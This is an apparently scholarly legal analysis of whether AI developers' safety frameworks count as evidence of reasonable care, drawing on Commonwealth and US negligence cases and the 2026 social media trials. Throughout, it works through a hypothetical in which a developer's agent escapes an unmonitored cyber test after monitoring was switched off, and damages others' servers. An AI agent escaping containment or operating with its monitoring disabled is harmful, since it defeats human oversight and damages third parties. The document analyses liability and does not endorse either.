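Lord Dyson also said that complying with an official code is often a good defence for an employer, but that it may fail if lobbying has weakened the code or newer science has made it out of date. These exceptions would apply at least as strongly to a standard that AI developers had written for themselves.

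### Canada and Australia

In *Nelson (City) v Marchi* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a city's own snow-clearing policy. Workers had ploughed snow into a bank along the kerb, and Taryn Marchi badly injured her leg crossing it to reach the pavement. The city argued that it had followed its policy and that courts should not second-guess political decisions about public money. The court accepted that some government decisions are immune from negligence claims, but held that this one wasn't, and that calling a decision a "policy" doesn't settle whether it is immune. It ordered a new trial on whether the city had taken reasonable care. A private developer like D can't claim this immunity.

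The same court judged police officers by the practice of their time in *Hill v Hamilton-Wentworth Regional Police Services Board* (2007). Officers investigating a series of robberies had shown witnesses a photograph of Jason Hill, who is Indigenous, with photographs of eleven white men. Hill spent more than a year in prison for a robbery he had not committed. The majority accepted that the line-up would not meet later standards, but found that a reasonable officer in 1995 might have used it. D could make a similar argument if continuous monitoring became normal only after its test.

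Canadian courts can admit evidence of safety improvements made after an accident. In *Sandhu v Wellington Place Apartments* (2008), which concerned a small child who fell from an apartment window, Ontario's Court of Appeal allowed evidence of what the landlord had changed afterwards. Such evidence is not an admission of negligence, and the judge must weigh its value as proof against the risk of prejudice. The American federal rule, by contrast, excludes evidence of later safety measures when it is offered to prove negligence.

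In New South Wales, section 5C of the Civil Liability Act 2002 provides that taking a precaution after an accident does not "of itself" create liability or amount to an admission. Queensland and Victoria have similar provisions. Because of the words "of itself", a judge may still consider the later precaution with other evidence. Australia's High Court had already accepted in *Nelson v John Lysaght* (1975) that a later change can help to show what was practicable. If D installed an automatic shut-off a week after the escape, an Australian judge could consider that fact in deciding whether D could have installed one earlier, but could not find D careless on that fact alone.

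Section 42 of the same Act lets a public authority use its compliance with general procedures and applicable standards as evidence that it acted properly. The section doesn't expressly let a plaintiff use a breach of those procedures as evidence against the authority, but it doesn't forbid this either. This is nearly the reverse of the one-way rule that plaintiffs would like, and it doesn't apply to private companies.

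The High Court has also been cautious about rules that a plaintiff says an organisation should have had. In *New South Wales v Fahy* (2007), a police officer developed post-traumatic stress disorder after her partner left her alone with a badly wounded robbery victim. She argued that the police should have had a system requiring partners to support each other at such scenes. A majority rejected the claim, partly because officers at a crime scene have other duties that may separate them. A judge considering D's promise could similarly ask whether monitoring would have interfered with anything important, though it is hard to think of anything it would have interfered with in a planned test on D's own computers.

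### D before an English judge

An English judge hearing the server owner's claim would almost certainly read D's framework. *Barrett* would not help D much, because D's promise was plainly about safety and the damage was to someone else's property. The judge would then ask why D had promised continuous monitoring, what D knew about this model, and what other careful developers did. Experts would probably give most of the evidence about other developers.

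The legal principle is the same as in Indiana, where D's promise would be evidence of reasonable care but would not define it. A mistake in applying that principle would be easier to detect in an English case, because the judge's reasoning appears in the judgment. If the judge wrote "D broke its promise and was therefore negligent", D's lawyers could see the error there. An Indiana appeals court examines what the judge told the jury, but the jury does not explain how it used the framework.

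The contrast with New York is larger. A New York judge who thought continuous monitoring clearly exceeded reasonable care would have to exclude the promise to do it from the jury's evidence. An English judge with the same opinion could leave the document in evidence and give it little weight. The judge could also hear all the experts before deciding how strict the promise was, which avoids the circularity in New York's test. England is therefore probably a safer place than New York for the server owner to rely on the framework.

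### Commonwealth claims against AI developers

As of early December 2026, no Commonwealth court appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer's safety policy is evidence of reasonable care. In England, the closest thing to guidance is a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the panel concluded existing law can largely deal with harm from AI. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel also thought that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. That view would help the server owner, since D's agent acted alone, but the statement does not bind any court.

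A Canadian court might have issued the first ruling after the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but the province sued OpenAI in California, as *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reported in September. The shooter had used OpenAI's chatbot, and the province argues that "one telephone call" from the company to the police could have prevented the attack. Survivors and families have also sued in the United States, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

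Canadian law could still matter in California, where a court may have to decide whether British Columbia's law governs some of the issues. Even if it does, the court would normally apply its own rules of evidence, so a California jury might see OpenAI's internal rules while applying a Canadian standard of care.

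## Proof that a safeguard was feasible and affordable

D might defend its unmonitored test by arguing that monitoring the agent continuously was impossible or too expensive. The server owner could then offer D's public promise as evidence that monitoring was feasible.

A precaution can be feasible even if reasonable care doesn't require it. A bus company could put a second employee on every bus to look out for pedestrians, but a reasonably careful company probably wouldn't, because the wages would far exceed the cost of the accidents avoided. Feasibility concerns only the burden *B* in Hand's formula, and jurors must still weigh that burden against the risk the precaution would have removed.

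### The police driving bulletins

The Supreme Court of California's *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) arose from a collision on Wilshire Boulevard in January 1962. Officer Abraham Weber was driving to a suspected bank robbery in the rain, with his siren and red lights on, when his car and Arthur Dillenbeck's collided at an intersection. Dillenbeck died two days later. Several witnesses said the light was green for Dillenbeck. Witnesses for his family put Weber's speed at 40 to 60 miles an hour, and Weber put it at 30.

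Dillenbeck's wife and son wanted to show the jury the police department's training bulletins on emergency driving. One advised officers to slow to about 15 miles an hour when driving against a signal through a blind intersection. Weber testified that a building partly blocked his view of the side street, and even by his own account he was going about twice the recommended speed. The trial judge excluded the bulletins, and the jury found for the city by ten votes to two. The Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment because the jury should have seen some of the bulletins.

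Justice Tobriner gave two grounds for using the bulletins as evidence of negligence. The first, which the court repeated two years later in *Grudt*, was that an employee's failure to follow a safety rule is itself evidence of carelessness. The second, and the only one that bears on feasibility, was that an employer's safety rules represent "an informed judgment as to the feasibility of certain precautions". Police could prevent many collisions by stopping at every red light, but they would also get to many robberies late. Jurors cannot easily judge how much an officer can slow down and still do the job, and the court was willing to treat the police department as an expert on that question.

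The city could still argue that a particular bulletin was overcautious. The court gave the example of advice to assume that all other motorists are partially deaf, inattentive and likely to be confused by a siren. Tobriner also doubted that employers would stop writing rules if plaintiffs could use them in court. Rules prevent accidents, so they almost certainly reduce the total damages an employer pays.

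Justice Burke, dissenting, thought the majority had taken a few sentences from the bulletins out of context and read them as rules, which they were never meant to be. The bulletins were two-page lessons from 1949, with cartoons, that explained the law and reported field tests. The majority answered that it didn't matter what a bulletin was called if it showed specifically how the employer had balanced safety against efficiency.

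Burke's objection works well against the disobedience ground, because an officer who departs from a lesson hasn't necessarily disobeyed an order. It matters less for feasibility, because a lesson based on field tests may be a better guide to what works than an order that nobody tested. However, one test that Burke mentioned measured how far away people could hear a siren, which helps explain why an officer should slow down but doesn't show that the police could do so and still respond in time.

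Tobriner built on the Supreme Court of California's *Powell v. Pacific Electric Railway Co* (1950). A train had hit a truck at a Los Angeles crossing after the truck's brakes failed, and a boy riding on the back died. The railway had a rule requiring drivers to slow down well before a crossing and then coast, so that they would have full braking power in an emergency. The court held the rule admissible because it showed the care the railway "thought appropriate", and approved a jury instruction that the rule was "not the law". The railway still won, because the jury could find that its driver had reasonably expected the truck to stop.

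The Indiana court in the Wal-Mart case later objected to relying on what a company thinks appropriate. Feasibility is a better reason for admitting the rule, because whether a train can slow down in time is a question of fact that doesn't depend on the railway's view of ordinary care. The driver in *Powell* testified that he had braked for 400 feet and was down to 25 miles an hour before he saw the truck. His testimony showed that a driver could slow down for the crossing in ordinary service, which the rule book alone could not show.

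### From a promise to proof of feasibility

For D's promise, the inference has five steps:

1. D promised to monitor its cyber tests continuously.
2. The people who approved the promise knew roughly what monitoring would involve and cost.
3. They concluded that D could do it without ruining its tests or spending too much.
4. Nothing important changed before the accident.
5. So D could probably have monitored this test.

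Step 2 is doubtful if D's communications staff wrote the promise without consulting engineers. The California court could assume that a police department knew about driving police cars, but a court could less easily assume that whoever drafted D's framework had estimated the cost of a monitoring system. Drafts, budgets and engineers' emails might show whether anyone had made an estimate.

A company can also adopt a rule and never carry it out. If D had never built a monitor, its promise would show only that it had once expected to be able to build one. Years of delay might suggest that engineers had tried and failed, or that nobody had tried.

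Some promises depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. A developer that promises to install a detector once a reliable one exists has not concluded that such a detector works. Similarly, Anthropic's plan to log its AI development work once AI can automate research is weaker evidence of what it could have logged earlier.

Step 4 can fail if the company has grown. D may have priced monitoring when it ran ten tests a year, and now it runs a thousand. But the extra tests also give agents many more chances to escape, so the higher cost doesn't by itself make monitoring unreasonable. Being short of money generally doesn't excuse D either, because the law compares it with a reasonably careful developer.

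In D's case, the best evidence of feasibility is the monitoring system itself, not the promise. D must have had one, because someone switched it off. D would have to explain why it couldn't leave the system on. It might argue that monitoring interfered with the agent and spoiled the results, and records of earlier monitored tests could show whether that was true.

D might do better to concede that monitoring was feasible. It could then argue that the owner no longer needs the framework to prove feasibility. In federal court, the concession would also remove one ground for showing jurors the safety measures that D added after the escape. But a California court could still admit the promise as evidence of what reasonable care required.

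### Two promised safeguards under Hand's formula

Suppose that an escape from D's tests would do $40 million of damage and that, without monitoring, the chance of an escape is 2 percent a year. Monitoring costs $300,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.5 percent. D's framework also promises that an outside security firm will attack each test environment before D uses it. This review costs $2 million a year and cuts the chance by another 0.3 percentage points. All of these numbers are invented.

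| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Reduction in the chance of an escape | Expected loss avoided each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | $300,000 | 1.5 percentage points | 0.015 × $40 million = $600,000 |
| Outside review | $2,000,000 | 0.3 percentage points | 0.003 × $40 million = $120,000 |

D promised both the monitoring and the outside review, and if it could pay for both, they were equally feasible. Hand's test requires only the monitoring, which costs half as much as the loss it prevents. D would not be negligent for leaving out the review, which costs nearly 17 times as much as it saves. Even a review that removed the whole 2 percent risk would save only $800,000.

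Jurors should consider the two safeguards separately. Together they cost $2.3 million and save $720,000, so D could make monitoring look too expensive by presenting them as a package.

The result for monitoring depends heavily on the probabilities. If the chance of an escape were only 1 percent without monitoring and 0.25 percent with it, monitoring would save $300,000, which is what it costs. Few developers, if any, have the accident records to tell a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent risk. Although D's promise is better evidence of the cost, it doesn't help much with the probabilities, because D may have been willing to pay for monitoring to reassure customers or protect its own models from theft.

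The $40 million covers everyone an escape might harm, so the calculation would be the same if this server owner had lost only $500,000. It would change if the outside review also removed a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an escape causing a $20 billion disaster. Removing that risk would be worth another $2 million a year, enough for the review to pass Hand's test.

D's argument that its framework was about catastrophes could therefore backfire, because the possibility of a catastrophe may make an expensive safeguard reasonable. The owner would still have to show that the review would have prevented this escape, and that damage to servers was one of the risks that made skipping the review careless.

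### Safer alternatives in product cases

Under strict products liability, a manufacturer that took reasonable care can still be liable for harm from a defective product. The server owner would have trouble using this doctrine, because D was still testing its agent and hadn't supplied it to anyone. A customer might use it against D over a released agent if the court treated the software as a product.

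One California test for a defective design is whether its risks outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider, among other things, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had. *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corporation*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 2018, arose from a crash that left Kim quadriplegic after he lost control of his 2005 Toyota Tundra pickup on a wet mountain road. He and his wife argued that the truck should have come with vehicle stability control, which brakes individual wheels to help the driver keep control.

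Toyota could hardly argue that installing the system on the Tundra was impossible, because it already sold the system as an option on that truck and as standard equipment on some of its SUVs. One of its engineers had recommended making it standard on the Tundra, and an expert put the extra cost at $300 to $350 a truck. The jury still found no design defect, after Toyota argued that the truck was safe without the system and that the system wouldn't have prevented the crash.

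The appeal concerned evidence that no manufacturer had made stability control standard on its 2005 pickups. The Supreme Court of California distinguished industry custom, or "what is done", from the state of the art, or "what can be done". It held that evidence of custom can help jurors understand the trade-offs in a design if competitors' choices reflect independent research and practical experience. A manufacturer can't use such evidence simply to show that it was no worse than its competitors. Justice Dato, concurring, thought that what everyone else does has no bearing on whether a manufacturer could design a better product.

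He had a point about feasibility, at least when nobody has adopted a precaution. If no company installs a device, the reason may be that buyers won't pay for it, as Toyota's market research suggested. But if even one company installs it, the device is clearly possible.

The plaintiffs used a competitor this way in the Eighth Circuit's *Sammie Sappington v. Skyjack, Inc.* (2008). Doyle Sappington, a carpenter, was on a raised scissor lift in Kansas City when its rear wheels dropped into a hole in the concrete. The lift tipped over, and he later died of his injuries. Skyjack built the lift in 1995, and its next model, from 1997, had stabilizing bars that dropped close to the ground.

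Sappington's family argued that Skyjack could have built the newer model two years earlier. Their expert relied on three pieces of evidence: a competitor had used similar protection since 1987, Skyjack's own memos showed that it was planning to add the protection in 1995, and a 1999 industry standard required lifts to stay upright when a wheel dropped into a hole.

The trial judge excluded the expert's opinion, partly because Skyjack couldn't have followed a 1999 standard in 1995. The Eighth Circuit agreed that it couldn't have, but held that the family could use the standard to help prove that the safer design was feasible. The family wasn't accusing Skyjack of violating the standard. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the lift was unreasonably dangerous.

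The 1999 standard was the weakest of the three pieces of evidence because it showed only what manufacturers could do in 1999. The competitor's lifts and Skyjack's memos were evidence that manufacturers could have done the same in 1995. Hurwitz and Lu contrast the case with one from Mississippi, in which a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974.

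Timing will matter even more for AI, because monitoring tools can improve a great deal in a year. Hurwitz and Lu expect plaintiffs to use new standards to show that earlier precautions were feasible, and defendants to object that this is hindsight. The law firm Hogan Lovells also describes hindsight as a likely defence. The defence would be weak for D, which had promised the monitoring before its test.

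Evidence that a safeguard was feasible is less useful in states with a different test for defects. In a 2022 case, the Eighth Circuit applied Arkansas law, under which a product is defective only if it is more dangerous than its users expected. An operator had overridden a machine's safety system and run it without its outriggers, knowing that this was dangerous. The claim failed despite the plaintiff's evidence that the manufacturer could have added more safety features.

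Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, wants to make proof of a missed precaution less important in negligence cases against AI developers. A plaintiff could reach the jury without further evidence of breach if a model's behavior was closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime. The server owner might well qualify, since a person who broke out of D's network and damaged someone else's servers would probably be committing a crime. But this is a proposal to change the law, so the owner would still be wise to prove that D could have monitored the test.

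### Using a rival's framework

Suppose D had promised only isolation, but a competitor, R, had promised to monitor all its cyber tests continuously. The owner might offer R's framework to show what D could have done.

According to an article in Lawfare, courts generally treat failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. One competitor's promise isn't an industry standard, but the owner doesn't need a standard to prove feasibility. A single working example is enough, as one company's radios were in *The T.J. Hooper*.

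R's framework, however, is only a promise to monitor its tests, and R may have broken that promise too. The competitor in *Sappington* had been building safer lifts for years. The owner would therefore want evidence that R did monitor its tests, perhaps from its system cards or a former engineer.

The hearsay rule is also a bigger obstacle for R's framework than for D's. The court in *Dillenbeck* admitted the bulletins as the city's own admissions, but R can't make admissions for D. The owner would probably need an expert who had studied how developers run such tests and could use R's framework in forming an opinion. The expert might not need to visit R's laboratory. In *Sappington*, it made no difference that the expert had learned about the competitor's lift from published literature and a video.

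Several frameworks with the same promise would be more persuasive than one, but only if the developers had worked out for themselves that monitoring was practical. If four companies had copied R's wording, their frameworks would add little. The condition in *Kim* that competitors' choices reflect independent research would be sensible here.

D could also point to differences between the two companies. R may have monitoring software that it doesn't sell, or its tests may last an hour while D's last a month. These differences could make monitoring impossible for D, but they are more likely to make it expensive. If monitoring cost R $300,000 a year and would have cost D $900,000, and each company would have avoided an expected loss of $600,000, Hand's test would require R, but not D, to monitor its tests.

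## Internal research and knowledge of risk in the social media trials

D's promise to monitor its tests is better evidence of how burdensome monitoring was than of how likely an escape was. To show the likelihood, the server owner would want to know what D had learned from its own research. A rule such as "We will monitor every cyber test" records what a company said it would do, while a finding such as "The agent got out of its test environment in one run out of fifty" records what it learned and would be just as true if the company had no rules.

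In March 2026, juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, after seeing some of the company's internal research. Those trials and related federal cases show how judges treat a technology company's findings about its own products.

### What a finding can prove

A plaintiff can use a company's findings to prove several things:

- The harm was foreseeable, because a reasonable company with this information would have expected it.
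- The company had notice, meaning that it had actually received information about the danger.
- The company should have warned people, because it knew of a danger that they didn't.
- The company deserves punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff, because it knew of the danger and carried on regardless.

A company's breach of its own rule is weaker evidence of most of these, because a company can adopt or break a rule without knowing of any particular danger.

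Courts' reasons for excluding strict internal rules mostly don't apply to research findings. New York courts exclude rules that require more care than the law does, but a finding doesn't require any care, so it can't be too strict. Virginia courts exclude a company's private rules partly because jurors might confuse them with the legal standard, a mistake they are less likely to make with a survey or a test result. The objective standard doesn't bar findings either, because a reasonably careful person takes account of the dangers they know about. However, the leading New York and Virginia decisions were about rules, so this is an inference from their reasoning.

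The fear that companies will write fewer safety rules if courts admit them as evidence applies at least as well to internal research, since outsiders may never notice that a company has stopped doing it. But if courts excluded internal findings, plaintiffs would often have no way to prove what a company knew.

Some documents contain both a finding and a rule. Suppose a manager at D wrote, "The agent got out last week, so nobody is to run another test unmonitored." A New York judge who thought the rule stricter than the standard of care could exclude it and still admit the statement that the agent got out.

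### The Los Angeles trial

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, known as K.G.M. or Kaley, was a 20-year-old woman who said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. She sued Meta, Google's YouTube, TikTok and Snap for negligence, including negligent failure to warn.

The companies relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. In November 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to end the case on that ground, holding that a jury could find that features such as infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts, had harmed K.G.M. independently of the posts' content (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025). This made the companies' own research on their features especially useful to K.G.M.

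K.G.M.'s failure-to-warn claim also required evidence that a warning would have made a difference. Neither K.G.M. nor her mother had ever seen a statement about Instagram's safety. Her mother had learned of the dangers from a television program and testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier.

Some of the research became public at a pretrial hearing, over repeated objections from the companies' lawyers. According to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*, Meta's documents said that beauty filters could worsen body dissatisfaction, and TikTok's described a "slot machine effect". Snap's documents connected compulsive use with "streaks", its count of the days on which users exchange messages. K.G.M.'s lawyer argued that she had suffered exactly these harms. The close match made the findings persuasive,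 as it had with the streetcar company's gong rule.

Kuhl also let expert witnesses discuss the companies' internal documents, as *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025) reported. In the New York subway case, by contrast, the plaintiff lost her verdict partly because an expert read the transit authority's rules aloud.

TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days and found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had acted with malice (Fortune, 2026). They voted ten to two on every question about negligence and failure to warn (Good Morning America, 2026). They awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70 percent (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026).

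In California, a plaintiff who wants punitive damages for negligence has to prove more than carelessness, usually by showing with clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted despicably and with "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. A company's findings matter because it can't consciously disregard a danger it doesn't know about. Knowledge alone isn't enough, since car makers know that some of their customers will die in crashes, and selling cars isn't malicious. The plaintiff also has to show what the company did with its knowledge.

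In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., quoted her ruling in *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). She found substantial evidence that Meta had consciously disregarded the safety of its young users and that YouTube had put profits ahead of young users' safety.

Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to Fortune (2026). Meta's public criticism of the ruling, quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, was about Section 230 and the First Amendment. If the companies win on those grounds, K.G.M. could lose her award without the appeals court ruling on the use of internal research.

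### New Mexico's consumer protection case

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act. According to MLex, the state argued that Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety conflicted with internal research the company had largely kept secret. The evidence included internal messages and testimony from child safety experts.

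The state accused Meta of misleading the public, so it didn't have to prove that Meta had been careless toward a particular child. It used the research to show that Meta's statements were false or misleading and that Meta knew this. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury agreed Meta had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about the platforms' effects on children's mental health.

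The jurors deliberated for less than a day, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). They found 75,000 violations, and the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each brought the total to $375 million, according to a New Mexico Department of Justice briefing to legislators. Meta said it would appeal. In a second phase without a jury, the judge considered whether Meta had also created a public nuisance.

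The penalty depended on the number of violations, so it is a poor guide to how much an injured person could recover for negligence. The Los Angeles award for one person's injuries was $6 million, half of it in punitive damages.

### The federal cases

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers is handling a large group of similar lawsuits in federal court in California. In one of them, the school district of Breathitt County, in rural Kentucky, sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for negligence and public nuisance. The district said that students' compulsive use of social media had cost it $2.2 million to $3 million in staff time.

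In February 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the claims to go to trial (*Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment*). She cited evidence that TikTok knew minors lacked "the executive mental function to control their screen time". Meta had projected that more than 99 percent of teenage Instagram users would not use its tool for limiting screen time.

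The companies replied that even if they could foresee harm to students, they could not foresee harm to school districts. The judge pointed to documents about how the companies had pursued students at school. In 2015, for example, a Meta employee wrote about optimizing for "sneaking a look at your phone under your desk". Meta also planned its growth one high school at a time. A jury could infer that a company with such plans should have expected trouble in classrooms.

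The order also limited the failure-to-warn claim. The judge, quoting an earlier decision, wrote that companies have no duty to warn users of "a general possibility of harm". The school district could continue with the claim because it had evidence that the companies knew of harm from specific features. The limit comes from Section 230 cases, so it doesn't govern every negligence claim, but the distinction between general and specific knowledge is useful in others.

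State attorneys general brought another of the federal cases, accusing Meta of deceiving the public, treating young users unfairly and collecting children's data unlawfully. In its June *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compares the company's public statements with its internal research. In 2021, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told Congress that he did not believe the research suggested Meta's products were addictive. A 2019 company presentation on teenagers' well-being had said that "addiction is common on IG". A 2023 presentation reported that 56 percent of teenage Instagram users surveyed found it difficult to manage their time on social media.

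Meta argued that some employees' beliefs did not prove what its spokespeople knew. Gonzalez Rogers accepted that individual knowledge might matter, but found enough evidence of it for a trial. In 2019, for example, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, received an email with statistics on problematic use, copied to Mosseri. Zuckerberg also testified that Meta knew such use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. At this stage, the judge had to read the evidence in the states' favor, so she decided only that jurors could believe their account.

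Meta then asked the judge to keep its internal studies out of the trial. *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230* (Daily Journal, 2026) reported that she refused in July because the studies were relevant to whether Meta's statements were false and whether Meta knew it. She wrote that excluding them all would "effectively disembowel the case" and that evidence can't be excluded just because it hurts the defendant. But she accepted that some examples might be unfairly prejudicial while proving little, and let Meta file a narrower request.

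Four states were due to begin their trial on August 17. On August 26, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and some US territories (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). It also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook (ABC News, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026).

A settlement doesn't establish whether the states' claims were valid, and federal evidence rules generally prevent another plaintiff from using it to prove that they were. The judge's rulings on the internal studies are a better guide for later cases, although other courts don't have to follow them.

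### How much an internal study proves

The social media companies responded to this evidence by challenging the plaintiffs' experts, whom they accused of "over-extrapolating from the data" and "cherry-picking across and even within studies". Meta also argued that the science of social media addiction was uncertain and that the standard diagnostic manuals didn't list it as a disorder. After the Los Angeles verdict, Meta said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

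A company can also object that an internal study was small or exploratory. This objection is a good one if the plaintiff uses the study to prove what caused an injury. The 56 percent in Meta's survey were teenagers describing their own difficulty. The survey had no comparison group of teenagers without Instagram, and it could not show that Instagram had made K.G.M. depressed. She needed other evidence for that, including expert testimony.

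The objection is weaker if the plaintiff uses the study to prove notice. A small study can give a company a good reason to run a larger one. An engineer's warning can do the same even if it turns out to be wrong, because the question is what a careful company would have done after receiving it. For the same reason, the hearsay rule doesn't keep out an outsider's warning if the plaintiff offers it only to show that the company received it.

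In a deception case, an inconclusive study could support either side. An executive who honestly thought the research was inconclusive wasn't lying when he said so. But a company would mislead the public by calling the research reassuring if its own studies had found signs of harm.

The complaint about selective quotation also has some merit. One Meta employee wrote "IG is a drug" in an internal message, but that may show only that the employee was worried or exaggerating. A formal study that reached senior executives is harder to dismiss. Both trials drew on millions of internal documents, according to TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*, and any archive that large will contain some embarrassing remarks. The company can ask for the jury to see the rest of the conversation, and the judge can exclude messages that are more inflammatory than informative.

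### From "cyber misuse" to a particular escape

AI developers publish much of the kind of information that Meta kept private in their frameworks and system cards. If a developer is sued, its own publications can count as admissions that it knew of a risk. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that state lawsuits filed in October already cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving its agents.

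Publishing a risk also helps a developer defend against claims that it misled the public. New Mexico accused Meta of making public statements that contradicted its researchers' findings. D could answer a similar accusation by pointing to its system card. The card wouldn't help much against the server owner, who is suing over damage, not deception. D also couldn't say that the card had warned the owner, who had no reason to read it.

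The harder question is how specific D's knowledge has to be. Suppose D's framework lists "cyber misuse" as a risk. The phrase refers to people using a model to attack computers, but D's agent got out by itself during a test. Listing the risk shows that D knew its models might be able to damage computers, which may be enough to help establish a duty of care. But it is very weak evidence that a careful developer would have expected this test to go wrong.

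| What D had written before the escape | What D therefore knew | Help in proving that this escape was foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyber misuse" in a list of risks | People might use its models to attack computers | Slight |
| A promise to isolate and monitor models with high cyber capability | Testing such a model might endanger other systems | Moderate |
| A system card reporting that this model broke into 12 of 20 practice servers | The agent could damage servers if it reached them | Strong on the damage, weak on the escape |
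| A report that this agent left its test environment once in 50 runs | The agent could get out | Strong |

The second and third documents are more useful together, because a developer that knows its agent can break into servers, and has promised to isolate it for that reason, can't easily say it never imagined the two problems occurring together. The fourth document would probably be the owner's best evidence, unless D had fixed the weakness before the next test.

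A test result also provides an estimate of the probability in Hand's formula, which a risk category can't. If each of D's runs carries an independent 2 percent chance of escape, the chance of at least one escape in 35 runs is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51 percent.

D could fairly object that 50 runs is a small sample. With one escape in 50 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 11 percent by a standard statistical method, so the 2 percent figure is uncertain. But the agent did escape, and a careful developer that was unsure of the rate would investigate, or at least leave the monitoring on.

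Findings can also help D. If D had run 500 similar tests without an escape, the same kind of calculation would put the escape rate below about 0.7 percent, and D could use that record to argue that an escape was unlikely.

D might also argue that nobody can foresee what an autonomous agent will do. *Operational Agency* warns that an AI system's independence can hide what the people behind it foresaw, and suggests looking for evidence of that foresight in the system's features. In D's case, the test report is simpler evidence. D didn't have to predict each step the agent would take if it already knew that the agent sometimes got out.

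Tests of D's safeguards matter too. In the states' case against Meta, Gonzalez Rogers cited an internal document suggesting that tools for taking breaks from the company's apps "weren't effective at reducing behaviors". If D had found that its monitor missed a third of simulated escapes, it could not treat the monitor as sufficient protection, even in tests where it kept the monitor running.

Punitive damages would depend on who at D knew about the earlier escape. In California, a company generally has to pay them only if an officer, a director or a manager with real control over company policy knew of the danger and disregarded it, or approved of what the employee did. Suppose the engineer who switched off the monitoring had read the report of the earlier escape, but no senior manager had. The report would be powerful evidence of negligence, and D would normally be liable for its engineer's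 carelessness, but the owner would still have trouble getting punitive damages. The owner would have a much stronger claim to them if D's chief executive had received the report and then approved unmonitored tests to save time.

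## Vague, conditional and disclaimed wording

D promised to test its most dangerous models "only in isolated environments under continuous monitoring," and anyone with D's logs could check whether the monitoring was on. Real safety frameworks contain few promises this easy to check. A plaintiff who reads a real framework closely may find that the developer broke no promise, or that nobody can tell whether it did.

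Suppose D had promised "appropriate safeguards" instead. To decide whether D broke that promise, jurors would first have to decide which safeguards were appropriate. That is almost the same as deciding what reasonable care required, which is the main question in the case, so the promise would not help them answer it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's obligations under California and EU law, says that OpenAI "implements appropriate safety mitigations". A few pages later, the wording is much more definite: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolated environments and can't freely send data out. OpenAI also says its "environments are continuously monitored". Both statements are in a chapter on security, so OpenAI could dispute whether they cover the testing of an agent. But an engineer could check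 whether they were true on a particular day, and jurors could understand the answer.

A clause can be vague even if it includes a number. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. Someone still has to estimate whether the models could do this, and Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

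### Four kinds of clause

The clauses in these documents fall into four kinds:

- A fixed commitment is a promise to do something specific, with no conditions.
- A conditional commitment is a promise to do something specific if a stated event happens.
- A discretionary judgment leaves the developer to decide what is adequate, appropriate or sufficient.
- A statement of aim describes what the developer hopes to achieve.

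All four appear in the large developers' current policies. Anthropic's dates from July 2026 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was replacing it, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

| Kind | Clause | Developer | What would show a breach |
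|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commitment | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." | Anthropic | More than six months without a report |
| Conditional commitment | "Until we have specified safeguards … halt further development" | OpenAI | A model reached the Critical level and development went on before OpenAI had specified the safeguards |
| Discretionary judgment | "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate" | Google DeepMind | Nobody made the assessment, or nobody believed it |
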